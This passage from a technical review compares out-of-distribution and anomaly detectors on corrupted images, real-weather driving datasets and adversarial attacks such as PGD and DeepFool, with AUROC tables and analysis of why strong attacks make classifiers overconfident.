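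Confidence-based scores detect geometric changes best. Energy reaches an AUROC of 0.74 on rotation, 0.70 on shear and 0.69 on translation, compared with 0.61, 0.59 and 0.58 for Mahalanobis distance. All five methods detect tilt poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57. Translation may be detectable because a shift can push part of the object out of a picture only 32 pixels wide. The shift itself should have little effect, since a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. When Kozyra and Reinert padded handwritten digits to keep them in the frame, translations hardly changed their own detector's score, although rotations did.

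Among the blurs, defocus is hard to detect, and the five scores perform almost equally on it. Frosted-glass blur is easier for all of them except ODIN. Frosted-glass blur smooths the image but also shuffles nearby pixels, which adds irregular detail.

The five detectors differ most clearly on noise. ODIN scores below 0.5 on all four kinds of noise in CIFAR-10-C, so it tends to rate noisy photographs as more normal than clean ones, while the other four detectors score between 0.60 and 0.73. ODIN does best on corruptions that smooth or flatten an image and worst on those that add fine detail. This may be because ODIN makes a small change to the image that raises the score by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient, and noise may enlarge the gradient. Kozyra and Reinert did not test this explanation. The effect also does not occur on every network, since ODIN scored 0.990 on BROAD's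 severe Gaussian noise with a ResNet-50.

Gaussian noise is also much harder to detect in CIFAR-10-P, which changes images in small steps, than in CIFAR-10-C. MSP scores 0.51 on this noise in CIFAR-10-P and 0.63 in CIFAR-10-C.

### Corruption signals in earlier layers

A network may still contain information about a corruption when the scores at its end are low. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer of a ResNet-18 instead of to the logits. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they picked the layer that best separated clean images from corrupted ones.

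| Corruption | Energy from the logits | Energy from the best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.713 | 0.967 |
| Brightness | 0.565 | 0.830 |
| Contrast | 0.924 | 0.999 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.732 | 0.874 |
| Defocus blur | 0.847 | 0.973 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.858 | 0.885 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.844 | 0.997 |

The right-hand column gives an upper limit on performance, because Guglielmo and Masana chose the layer after seeing the results and reversed the score wherever a layer gave corrupted images lower energy than clean ones. A usable detector would have to make both choices without knowing the corruption. The gains are still informative. Early layers respond to edges and simple local patterns, which corruptions alter directly, while later layers may discard those changes because they do not affect the class.

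For new classes, the best layers tended to be later in the network, so no single layer suited every case. Guglielmo and Masana tried to avoid choosing a layer by feeding the energies of all layers into a second detector, such as KNN. On average, none of these combinations detected new classes better than the energy of the logits did.

They also retrained the network to produce low energy for CIFAR-10 images and high energy for ImageNet images at every hidden convolutional layer. Training it to recognise unfamiliar objects in this way did not reliably improve its detection of corrupted images. The AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.798 on brightness but fell from 0.898 to 0.760 on Gaussian blur. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 82.3% to 78.2%.

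### From mild to severe corruption

Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, provide the most detailed results by severity. They tested nine detector set-ups on ImageNet with 19 corruptions at all five levels. The next table covers four of them:

- MOODv2 uses a transformer that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images.
- NNGuide, here with a ResNet-50, combines the classifier's confidence with a comparison to the nearest training images.
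- FDBD uses the distance from an image's features to the boundaries between classes.
- RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features before scoring.

Each cell gives the AUROC at severity 1 and then at severity 5.

| Corruption | MOODv2 | NNGuide | FDBD | RankFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 → 0.970 | 0.695 → 0.922 | 0.718 → 0.910 | 0.851 → 0.936 |
| Snow | 0.623 → 0.772 | 0.749 → 0.952 | 0.729 → 0.944 | 0.908 → 0.972 |
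| Brightness | 0.542 → 0.622 | 0.565 → 0.747 | 0.621 → 0.727 | 0.809 → 0.896 |
| Contrast | 0.596 → 0.864 | 0.541 → 0.992 | 0.761 → 0.999 | 0.832 → 0.974 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.602 → 0.871 | 0.648 → 0.957 | 0.672 → 0.931 | 0.840 → 0.954 |
| Defocus blur | 0.696 → 0.954 | 0.747 → 0.972 | 0.792 → 0.976 | 0.881 → 0.961 |
| Shot noise | 0.583 → 0.801 | 0.681 → 0.979 | 0.707 → 0.984 | 0.882 → 0.985 |
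| All 19 corruptions | 0.603 → 0.818 | 0.643 → 0.914 | 0.709 → 0.923 | 0.863 → 0.959 |

Severity can matter more than the choice of detector. On contrast, NNGuide is barely better than guessing at severity 1 and almost perfect at severity 5. From severity 1 to 5, MOODv2's score rises from 0.700 to 0.970 on fog but only from 0.542 to 0.622 on brightness, so it detects the weakest fog better than the strongest brightness change. Its FPR95 falls from 82.5% to 11.4% on fog but only from 93.8% to 88.2% on brightness.

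The ranking of detectors also changes with severity. On fog, MOODv2 is third of the four at severity 1 and first at severity 5. A detector that does well on new classes can still do poorly on mild corruption. MOODv2 averages 0.971 on the three ImageNet test sets whose classes differ most from the known ones, but 0.603 on corruptions at severity 1.

More severe corruptions aren't always easier to detect. On elastic stretching, MOODv2 scores 0.759 at severity 2 but 0.632 at severity 3. The severity levels of this corruption probably differ in the kind of distortion as well as the amount.

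Some of the other results look like mistakes. SCALE's average falls from 0.887 at severity 1 to 0.727 at severity 2, and its result on Gaussian noise from 0.991 to 0.668. Caetano and colleagues describe this as a real loss of performance, but ASH, a closely related method on the same network, improves steadily from 0.736 to 0.939. ASH's results for fog are almost identical to its results for frost. For MOODv2, the labels of Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and frosted-glass blur seem to have been switched, because the row labelled "Gaussian blur" closely tracks the rows for other kinds of noise.

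### How DisCoPatch works

Caetano and colleagues propose DisCoPatch, a detector that is a separate network and does not use a classifier's activations. During training, a variational autoencoder compresses small patches of ImageNet photographs into short codes and rebuilds the patches from them. It also makes new patches from random codes. A discriminator learns to tell real patches from these artificial ones.

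Rebuilt patches usually lack fine detail, like blurred photographs, while patches made from random codes often have too much, like noisy ones. The autoencoder also learns to fool the discriminator. As its patches become more realistic, the discriminator must learn a tighter boundary around real images.

"Adversarially" in the paper's full title, *Taming Adversarially-driven Batch Statistics for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, refers to this contest, not to adversarial perturbations of a classifier's input. The paper's benchmarks contain no such attacks.

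After training, only the discriminator remains. It takes 64 random patches of 64 by 64 pixels from one image, scores each patch and averages the scores. Its layers use batch normalisation, which rescales each activation x:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β are learned numbers. A trained network normally uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ from its training data. DisCoPatch instead computes them for each image, using its 64 patches as the batch.

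An experiment on whole images shows why the patches must come from a single image. The AUROC on new classes similar to the known ones was 0.384 with μ and σ from training, and 1.000 with μ and σ from batches of 256 test images. But each test batch contained only normal images or only anomalous ones, so its statistics revealed which kind it contained. Patches from one image share a source, so the images don't need to be sorted first. Batch normalisation also worked better on corruptions than two alternatives, scoring 0.972 compared with 0.862 and 0.785.

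DisCoPatch averages an AUROC of 0.972 over all corruptions and severities in the paper's results, although the abstract gives 0.955. The average is already 0.965 at severity 1. As severity increases, AUROC rises from 0.982 to 0.997 on fog and from 0.914 to 0.948 on brightness. JPEG compression is the detector's weak point, where AUROC falls from 0.836 to 0.781 as the compression gets stronger.

Differences in how the clean and corrupted images were prepared may inflate these scores. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files of 224 by 224 pixels, which DisCoPatch enlarges to 256 by 256, while the clean images come from a collection already at the larger size. A network that has learned to detect missing detail could respond to the enlargement as well as to the corruption. Testing clean images saved and enlarged in the same way would show how much this affects the scores.

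### Why BROAD's scores are higher

MSP's AUROC is 0.867 on BROAD's corruptions, which are all at severity 5, and 0.61 on CIFAR-10-C. The ImageNet results by severity suggest roughly how much of this 0.26 difference is due to severity. On ImageNet, the AUROC at severity 5 is higher than the average over all five levels by 0.10 for FDBD, 0.11 for MOODv2 and 0.13 for NNGuide. An effect of that size would account for somewhat less than half of the difference.

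It could account for more of the gap if the CIFAR-10-C images were mostly mild. Kozyra and Reinert describe the five severity levels but do not state how many images they took from each. For all the detectors they compare with their own, the FPR95 values on CIFAR-10-C are multiples of 1/5,000, which suggests that they scored 5,000 of the 50,000 images available per corruption. If most of these came from severity 1, the ImageNet results would predict a difference of 0.21 to 0.27, roughly the whole gap.

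On the same four corruption types that BROAD uses, MSP averages 0.59 in the CIFAR-10-C results, slightly below its average over all 19, so BROAD's choice of corruptions explains none of the difference. The experiments also differ in image size, number of classes and network. Kozyra and Reinert's ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on CIFAR-10 for five epochs (passes through the data).

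Small images don't necessarily lead to low scores. Energy scores from the logits of Guglielmo and Masana's own ResNet-18 average 0.78 over the same 19 corruptions, compared with 0.63 for Kozyra and Reinert. Guglielmo and Masana don't state the severity either, so the difference could come from the images or from how the network was trained.

### Corrupting images that are already out-of-distribution

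Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, applied 22 corruptions to images of new classes, which a CIFAR-10 detector should flag even without corruption. They measured the FPR95, which here is the share of new-class images that the detector accepts. They expected corruption to lower this rate, since it should make unfamiliar images look even more unusual.

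For the Mahalanobis detector, geometric changes and blur raised the miss rate about fivefold on two of the four photo and digit datasets. The rate rose from 10.8% to roughly half on VOC12, which contains everyday photographs, and from 7.3% to over a third on ImageNet. The same changes modestly lowered the miss rate on handwritten digits and a set of photographs from the internet. The rate for the internet photographs could not have risen fivefold, because the detector already missed 76.5% of them without corruption. Noise tended to lower miss rates.

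These results are consistent with the higher AUROCs for severe blur on ImageNet because the two experiments compare different images. Shift detection on ImageNet-C compares a clean image of, say, a dog with a blurred version, and the detector succeeds if blur makes the image look stranger. Song and colleagues compared clean CIFAR-10 images with blurred images of unknown objects, so the detector fails if blur makes those objects look more familiar. Both can happen with the same detector, since blur can move a dog's activations away from those of the training images while removing the details that distinguish an unknown object from the known classes.

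In practice, image corruption from weather or the camera can hide a new object. A detector that flags every blurred image of a dog may still miss a blurred image of an object that was not in its training data.

### Photographed weather

Almost all of these results come from corruptions that a program adds to clear photographs. This gives the experimenter two versions of the same scene that differ only in the corruption. But the program may leave out features of real weather. ImageNet-C's fog, for example, ignores distance, because ordinary photographs don't record how far away each object is.

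Driving datasets can come closer to real fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes Foggy Cityscapes, whose makers added fog to clear street scenes with the Koschmieder model. In its usual form, the model mixes each pixel's clear colour J with the colour A of the fog:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. With β at 0.02 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its colour, while one 100 metres away keeps only 14%. Distant objects fade first, as in real fog. But the simulated fog is equally dense everywhere, and the model adds no wet roads, drops on the lens or headlight glare.

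There are fewer photographs of real bad weather. Foggy Driving contains 101 images, so a single image changes an error rate by about one percentage point. *ACDC* (2021) contains 4,006 driving images, divided about equally among fog, night, rain and snow. Studies of such images often measure how well perception still works, not whether a detector flags the images as out-of-distribution. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), for example, tests how well networks trained on clear daytime scenes find objects in all four ACDC conditions.

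Few studies test out-of-distribution detectors on photographs of real weather. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) computed image features with large general-purpose vision models and fitted a probability density to the features of ordinary street scenes. They flagged images whose features had low density. Across 12 synthetic and real datasets, this approach detected shifts better than existing methods. Discarding the flagged images also improved the results of a network that labels each pixel of a street scene.

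Real photographs make such a test more realistic but harder to interpret. If the normal images come from one dataset and the snowy ones from another, the camera and the streets may differ too, and a detector can succeed without responding to snow. ACDC pairs its images with pictures of the same places in normal conditions, and comparing these pairs would remove much of this difference.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built an alarm for networks that locate objects. Confidence is a poor guide for such networks in severe conditions, because heavy fog may leave no detected objects at all, and then there are no low-confidence detections to trigger an alarm. Their method takes activations from several layers and trains a small additional network to turn them into a vector z of length 1. During training, they give two different photographs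 the same random combination of blur, noise and other damage, and pull the two vectors together. They push apart the vectors of photographs with different damage. The result depends mainly on the damage and much less on the content. An image's score is

S(x) = 1 − z(x) · μ

where μ is a reference vector computed from clean images. A larger score means a more damaged image.

Becker and colleagues report that the score separates clear images well from images with natural weather damage, although it was trained only on synthetic damage. This is encouraging evidence that a detector trained on artificial corruption can also work on real corruption. The result may not extend to MSP, energy or a Mahalanobis score from an ordinary classifier, since those scores are not trained to recognise damage. Neither Becker and colleagues nor Keser and colleagues test adversarial attacks, so their experiments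 don't show whether the detectors that work best in real weather also work on attacked images.

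## Experiments by type and strength of attack

Corruptions usually become easier to detect as they get stronger, but attacks can become harder to detect. On one CIFAR-10 network, MSP's AUROC falls from 0.50 to 0.16 as the AutoAttack budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255. Detection also depends on the type of attack, because some attacks stop once the classifier gives a wrong answer and others continue.

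### Sixteen detectors against four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues ran 16 post-hoc detectors on images they had attacked with PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and masked PGD. The table shows AUROCs for 12 of the detectors with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where PGD and FGSM had a budget of 4/255.

| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| MaxLogit | 0.001 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.107 |
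| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| ODIN | 0.009 | 0.726 | 0.655 | 0.159 |
| ReAct | 0.042 | 0.741 | 0.629 | 0.201 |
| ASH | 0.002 | 0.700 | 0.609 | 0.085 |
| SCALE | 0.002 | 0.663 | 0.578 | 0.069 |
| Gram matrices | 0.001 | 0.597 | 0.550 | 0.044 |
| ViM | 0.052 | 0.713 | 0.599 | 0.245 |
| KNN | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| RMDS | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.510 |
| MDS | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |

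Under PGD, nine of the 16 detectors have an AUROC below 0.01. Energy's is 0.0012, meaning that it scores the attacked image as more anomalous than the clean one in only about 12 of every 10,000 pairs. MDS separates the same images almost perfectly. On DeepFool, however, MDS is no better than guessing, and MSP does better than MDS.

The attacks' success rates don't explain these differences. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 93% of images, PGD on 99.97% and DeepFool on all of them, but the energy detector scored 0.744, 0.001 and 0.638 respectively. Lorenz and colleagues advise against testing with FGSM because its single step makes it weaker than PGD. Testing with FGSM can also change which detector looks best, since energy scores highest on FGSM and MDS on PGD. No detector scores above 0.66 on DeepFool, so none would detect it reliably on this network.

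Masked PGD changes a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of a standard 224 by 224 image. The patch is visible to people, but most of these images still get more normal energy scores than clean ones. MDS scores 0.900 and RMDS only 0.510. The patch may shift activations mainly in directions that all classes share, where RMDS cancels the signal.

Lorenz and colleagues say that the two Mahalanobis methods partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on this network. This overstates the results, since MDS scores only 0.529 on FGSM and RMDS performs close to chance on masked PGD.

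They also tested a ResNet-18 on each of the two CIFAR datasets, with a PGD budget of 8/255:

| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.270 | 0.659 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.245 | 0.654 |
| KNN | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.431 | 0.631 |
| RMDS | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.810 |
| MDS | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.842 | 0.525 |

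MSP and energy again score below 0.5 on PGD, but not as far below as on ImageNet, even though the budget is twice as large. One possible reason is that CIFAR images contain only 3,072 numbers, so an attack has fewer small changes to add up. Another is that the CIFAR-10 network is 95% accurate and probably very confident on clean images, so an attack has less room to exceed that confidence. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

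High confidence on clean images may also explain why MSP detects DeepFool best on CIFAR-10. DeepFool leaves two classes with nearly equal probabilities, which is unusual for a network that normally gives one class a high probability. On ImageNet, where many classes resemble each other, clean photographs also produce near-ties.

In all three experiments, RMDS beats MDS on DeepFool but loses to it on PGD. This fits the earlier worked example, where RMDS was better at picking out a point halfway between two classes. RMDS is also the only one of the 16 detectors whose AUROC never falls below 0.5 in these experiments. Still, a detector with a fairly high AUROC can miss many attacks. On CIFAR-10, an MDS threshold that accepts 95% of clean images also accepts 48% of PGD images.

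This section omits the paper's results for ImageNet-200 and for Swin-T, a transformer. The two sets of AUROCs are identical, although the networks and test images differ, which suggests a copying error.

### Why a strong attack raises confidence

PGD's formula explains why its images get such normal scores. PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which for the correct class y is

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y

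The derivative of this loss with respect to a logit zⱼ is pⱼ for a wrong class and pⱼ − 1 for the correct one. The next table shows these derivatives for three logits, where the first class is correct.

| Stage | Logits | Probabilities | Derivatives of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | −0.16, 0.11, 0.04 |
| After the label has changed | 1, 6, 1 | 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | −0.99, 0.99, 0.01 |

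In the second row the classifier is already wrong, but the loss still rises if the second logit grows. Once a wrong class k dominates, the loss is approximately z_k − z_y, which has no upper limit, so PGD keeps widening the gap until it runs out of steps or reaches its perturbation budget. Here MSP has risen from 0.84 to 0.99 and −E from 4.17 to 6.01, so the attacked image appears more normal than the clean one on both scores.

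FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the clean image, before any wrong class has the highest score. DeepFool stops at the decision boundary. Both attacks can change the label without making the network unusually confident, which is consistent with the higher AUROCs of MSP and energy on these attacks.

MSP can't exceed 1, and many clean images come close to that limit. Energy has no such limit, so PGD can push energy scores further beyond those of clean images. This may be why the AUROC on the ResNet-50 is 0.001 for energy and 0.041 for MSP.

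Gradient steps can produce high-confidence predictions even for images that show no object. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) started from random noise and followed the gradient until classifiers assigned the noise to a digit class with probability close to 100%. This also worked on networks trained to resist attack using adversarial images generated with PGD.

A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), found a similar effect in EPN, a detector that estimates how densely training data lie around an image. Under L∞ attacks, larger budgets raised EPN's density estimates for the attacked images until it could barely detect them. EPN gave a useful signal in the other attack settings tested, including L2-limited PGD.

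A very large logit can also be what gives an attack away to MDS. Since logits are weighted sums of activations, an extreme logit requires unusual activations. If m_k is the average of this logit over the training images of class k, and s_k is its standard deviation within classes, then the Mahalanobis distance to that class satisfies

d_k ≥ |z_k − m_k| / s_k

For example, a logit 16 standard deviations above its class average contributes at least 256 to the squared distance, enough to stand out in the earlier example with 2,048 axes. For any other class, m_k is the average of logit k over that class's images. This average is usually lower, so the bound is usually larger. A DeepFool image has no extreme logit, so this bound does not imply a large distance.

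### Changing the attacker's budget

Kozyra and Reinert varied the perturbation budget while keeping the network fixed. The detection scores responded differently, as measured by AUROC for individual attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

| Attack | Budget | MSP | Energy | KNN | Mahalanobis | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, L∞ | 2/255 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| AutoAttack, L∞ | 4/255 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
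| AutoAttack, L∞ | 8/255 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| PGD, L∞ | 2/255 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PGD, L∞ | 4/255 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| PGD, L∞ | 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| PGD, L2 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| PGD, L2 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| FGSM, L∞ | 4/255 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| FGSM, L∞ | 8/255 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

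MSP and energy fall steadily as PGD and AutoAttack get stronger. At a perturbation size of 2/255 they are near 0.5, probably because the network still classifies some attacked images correctly, places some near a decision boundary and confidently misclassifies others. By 8/255, most of the attacked images seem to be confidently misclassified.

Mahalanobis distance is weakest at 4/255 for both AutoAttack and PGD, which a test at 8/255 alone would miss. TASTE improves as the budget increases, but is worse than guessing at 2/255. Doubling FGSM's budget hardly affects any score.

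The L2 attacks change confidence more than the L∞ attacks relative to their L2 length. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255 has an L2 length of 0.87. PGD with an L∞ limit of 4/255 gives MSP an AUROC of 0.36, while PGD with an L2 limit of 0.5 gives 0.27. An L2 attack can concentrate its changes on the pixels that affect the prediction most, which an L∞ limit prevents.

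MSP averages 0.36 over these ten attacks, but its results on individual attacks range from 0.06 to 0.63. A paper that included more FGSM attacks would report a higher average for the same detector.

Scores also depend on the network. Lorenz and colleagues and Kozyra and Reinert both tested PGD at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but Kozyra and Reinert report much lower scores, with 0.13 against 0.44 for MSP and 0.58 against 0.84 for Mahalanobis distance. Their scores on FGSM are lower as well, which suggests that the networks' training contributes to the difference, although details of the attacks could also differ.

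### Thresholds on both sides

A score with an AUROC near zero still separates the two groups of images, but in the wrong order. Reversing the score would improve detection on those images but could worsen it on others. On a ResNet-50, reversing the energy score would raise its AUROC from 0.001 to 0.999 on the PGD images of Lorenz and colleagues, but lower it from 0.638 to 0.362 on DeepFool and from 0.911 to 0.089 on BROAD's severe corruptions.

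Kozyra and Reinert propose a two-sided rule for TASTE that flags images with unusually high or low scores. The rule subtracts the average score of training images from each image's score and flags the image if the absolute value of the result exceeds a threshold τ. They set τ so that a share α of normal images score above it. If normal scores are symmetric around zero after the subtraction, another share α lies below −τ, so the false-alarm rate is 2α. Setting τ from the absolute scores would keep the rate at α. The AUROCs in the table use TASTE's ordinary signed score, so they don't test the two-sided rule.

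The cost of a second threshold is easiest to calculate in a simple model. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian, and a corruption or attack shifts its centre without changing its spread. If the original score has AUROC a, the distance from the normal centre has AUROC

a² + (1 − a)²

When both scores are measured from the centre, the changed image's score is further from it than the original's if their difference and sum have the same sign. In this model the difference and the sum are independent, and each has probability a of pointing in the anomalous direction, which gives the formula.

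| Invented case | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Severe corruption | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Mild corruption | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Strong attack | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Attack that leaves scores unchanged on average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this model, a two-sided threshold detects strong attacks but is modestly worse than a one-sided threshold at detecting severe corruptions. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%, it detects 52% of severe corruptions, compared with 64% for the one-sided threshold. It also loses most of the already weak signal on mild corruptions.

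Real scores may not be Gaussian, but the ResNet-50 result gives a bound without that assumption. Energy's reversed AUROC on PGD is 0.9988, which is 0.0012 short of a perfect 1. If an upper limit on −E rejected 2.5% of clean images and missed a share m of the attacks, this shortfall would be at least 0.025m, so m is at most 4.8%. Adding the limit would therefore catch at least 95% of these PGD images, while ordinary use of the energy score misses nearly all of them.

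An upper limit would work less well for MSP, because many clean images already score close to the maximum of 1. It would also do little against an attack that leaves confidence in the normal range, as DeepFool can, and an attacker who knows the limit can stop before reaching it.

A second threshold needs almost no extra computation. In Kozyra and Reinert's ImageNet tests, the energy score took 6 milliseconds per image and Mahalanobis distance took 138. That gap may depend heavily on the implementation, since Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance added only 17% to a ResNet-50's running time.

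The Gaussian mixture by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, which did well on white-box PGD, extends the two-sided idea to several scores. On the ResNet-50, its eight-score version was also slightly better than energy on severe Gaussian noise (0.996 against 0.979), but worse on brightness (0.720 against 0.758). Brightness was the hardest of BROAD's corruptions for both methods, so the mixture's worse result there fits the simple model, though the other scores in the mixture could also have caused it.

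### Why BROAD's attack scores are higher

On the ResNet-50, energy averages 0.596 over BROAD's attacks, compared with the 0.001 that Lorenz and colleagues found for PGD. Much of the gap comes from averaging white-box PGD, where energy scored 0.185, with three sets of attacked images that energy detected better. Using only white-box PGD narrows the gap by about 70% for energy and by a little over half for MSP.

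One of those sets is transferred PGD, which mostly failed to fool the ResNet-50. A perturbation computed for a different network may affect the ResNet-50 much like weak noise, lowering its confidence slightly. Energy's 0.594 on these images fits what a mild corruption would produce, and it is little evidence of how well Energy detects attacks that succeed.

Failed attacks don't explain the rest of the gap. The error-detection test by Guille-Escuret and colleagues excludes failed attacks, yet energy still scored only 0.218 on white-box PGD, and MSP 0.381. These scores are well above those reported by Lorenz and colleagues, even though BROAD's perturbation budget is about three times as large.

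The two groups may have used different PGD settings or different trained weights. Their ResNet-50s had clean accuracies of 74.2% and 76.2%, so either the networks or the image preparation must have differed. ASH's scores differ even more, at 0.577 on BROAD's white-box PGD and 0.002 in the other study. The size of the inversion is uncertain, but its direction is consistent, because MSP scores below 0.5 on white-box PGD in both ImageNet studies and, at a budget of 8/255, in both CIFAR-10 studies.

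### Robust classifiers and less common attacks

Most of these experiments use classifiers that were not trained to resist attacks. The *MAD research update*, from the research group EleutherAI, compares a standard image classifier with one built to resist attack. MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for signs inside a network that it is producing its answer in an unusual way. The group worked mainly on language models but also ran an exploratory test on images.

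Mahalanobis distance on activations detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on the standard classifier, depending on the layer. On the robust classifier, it did no better than chance. This may be because robust training makes activations change less under attack, leaving the detector a weaker signal.

The group also tried attribution patching, which quickly estimates how much replacing part of a network's activations would change its output. The results depended heavily on the layer for the standard classifier and were slightly better than chance at most layers for the robust one. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* calls adversarial images "relatively easy" to detect with existing techniques, but that fits only the standard classifier, and the group did not attack the detectors themselves.

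Two newer detectors learn from examples of attacks, and their results disagree on how well this training carries over to other attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained its detector on PGD images and tested it on AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner, MI-FGSM and Flow. Detection remained strong across three datasets and three networks. The Carlini-Wagner result is notable because MDS did well on PGD but poorly on DeepFool, which, like Carlini-Wagner, searches for a small change.

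*NCCR* (2025) tests a detector that uses a measure computed by adding random noise to the image. The detector was trained on images attacked with FGSM, PGD or JSMA, or on all three types, and it detected JSMA images well only when trained on JSMA alone. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the noise, which is spread over the whole image, and JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels.

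## Detectors trained on examples of the failures they look for

Engineers can also train a second, usually small, classifier on examples of normal and anomalous images to tell the two groups apart by how the original classifier's layers respond to them. The second classifier learns from the examples whether high or low confidence is suspicious, so engineers don't have to decide beforehand. It can therefore flag PGD images whose MSP and energy scores look more normal than those of clean images.

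A high AUROC on the kind of anomaly used in training shows that the activations contain enough information to recognise that kind, but not that the detector will catch another. To test that, researchers have to leave the other kind out of training.

### Layer weights learned from one attack

An early example is the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues, which learns its layer weights from examples. A layer that doesn't help on the training examples gets a weight near zero. This keeps useless layers from adding noise, but it could also suppress a layer that would have helped detect a different attack.

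Lee and colleagues trained the detectors on 10% of the test images and evaluated them on the rest. In one experiment, they trained the detectors on the attack used for evaluation, and in the other, only on FGSM. The table gives AUROCs for both cases with a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses distances to neighbouring images to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around an image. The last detector combines the density of training images around the input with the classifier's confidence.

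| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.996 → 0.989 | 0.916 → 0.781 | 0.958 → 0.939 |
| LID | 0.963 → 0.954 | 0.885 → 0.719 | 0.822 → 0.775 |
| Density and confidence | 0.823 → 0.162 | 0.811 → 0.768 | 0.559 → 0.563 |

The Mahalanobis detector's score fell slightly on BIM and Carlini-Wagner but much more on DeepFool. Its DeepFool score of 0.781 is close to the 0.796 that Lorenz and colleagues measured on a smaller ResNet for a single-layer version trained without attacks, so training on FGSM may have helped little against DeepFool. The drop also depends on the network, since on a DenseNet, another convolutional network, the detector scored 0.834 on DeepFool whether it was trained on DeepFool or FGSM.

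The density-and-confidence detector fell to 0.162 on BIM, so it rated most attacked images as more normal than clean ones. It probably learned from FGSM that attacked images have low confidence or lie in sparse regions, whereas BIM, like PGD, tends to produce high confidence. A trained detector can thus suffer the same inversion as MSP if the attacks it was trained on shift confidence or density in the opposite direction from the attacks it is tested on.

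Lee and colleagues also used FGSM images in place of real examples of new classes. With the ResNet on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN, a collection of scenes, fell from 0.982 to 0.823. With the DenseNet, it fell only from 0.980 to 0.979.

The training sets for the attack experiments also contained normal images with random noise added. The description of the experiments doesn't state whether these noisy images were labeled normal or anomalous. If they were labeled normal, the detector learned to flag attacks but ignore one kind of corruption.

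### One linear classifier for attacks and corruptions

Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, tried to catch every kind of failure with one simple detector. They joined the penultimate activations a to the softmax probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the result:

f(x) = w · [a, sort(p)] + b

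The image counts as anomalous if f(x) is positive. Training chooses the weights w and offset b that maximize the margin between the two groups. The softmax probabilities are sorted from highest to lowest, so the first is always the top probability, whichever class it belongs to. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the SVM takes 2,048 activations and 10 probabilities as input.

All the anomalies were images that the classifier got wrong, and all the normal images were clean ones that it got right. The table shows AUROCs on CIFAR-10 from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the images, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been tested once. Each row except the last has its own SVM.

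| Misclassified images | MSP | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.945 | 0.982 |
| FGSM | 0.830 | 0.980 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.954 | 1.000 |
| All kinds together | 0.925 | 0.969 |

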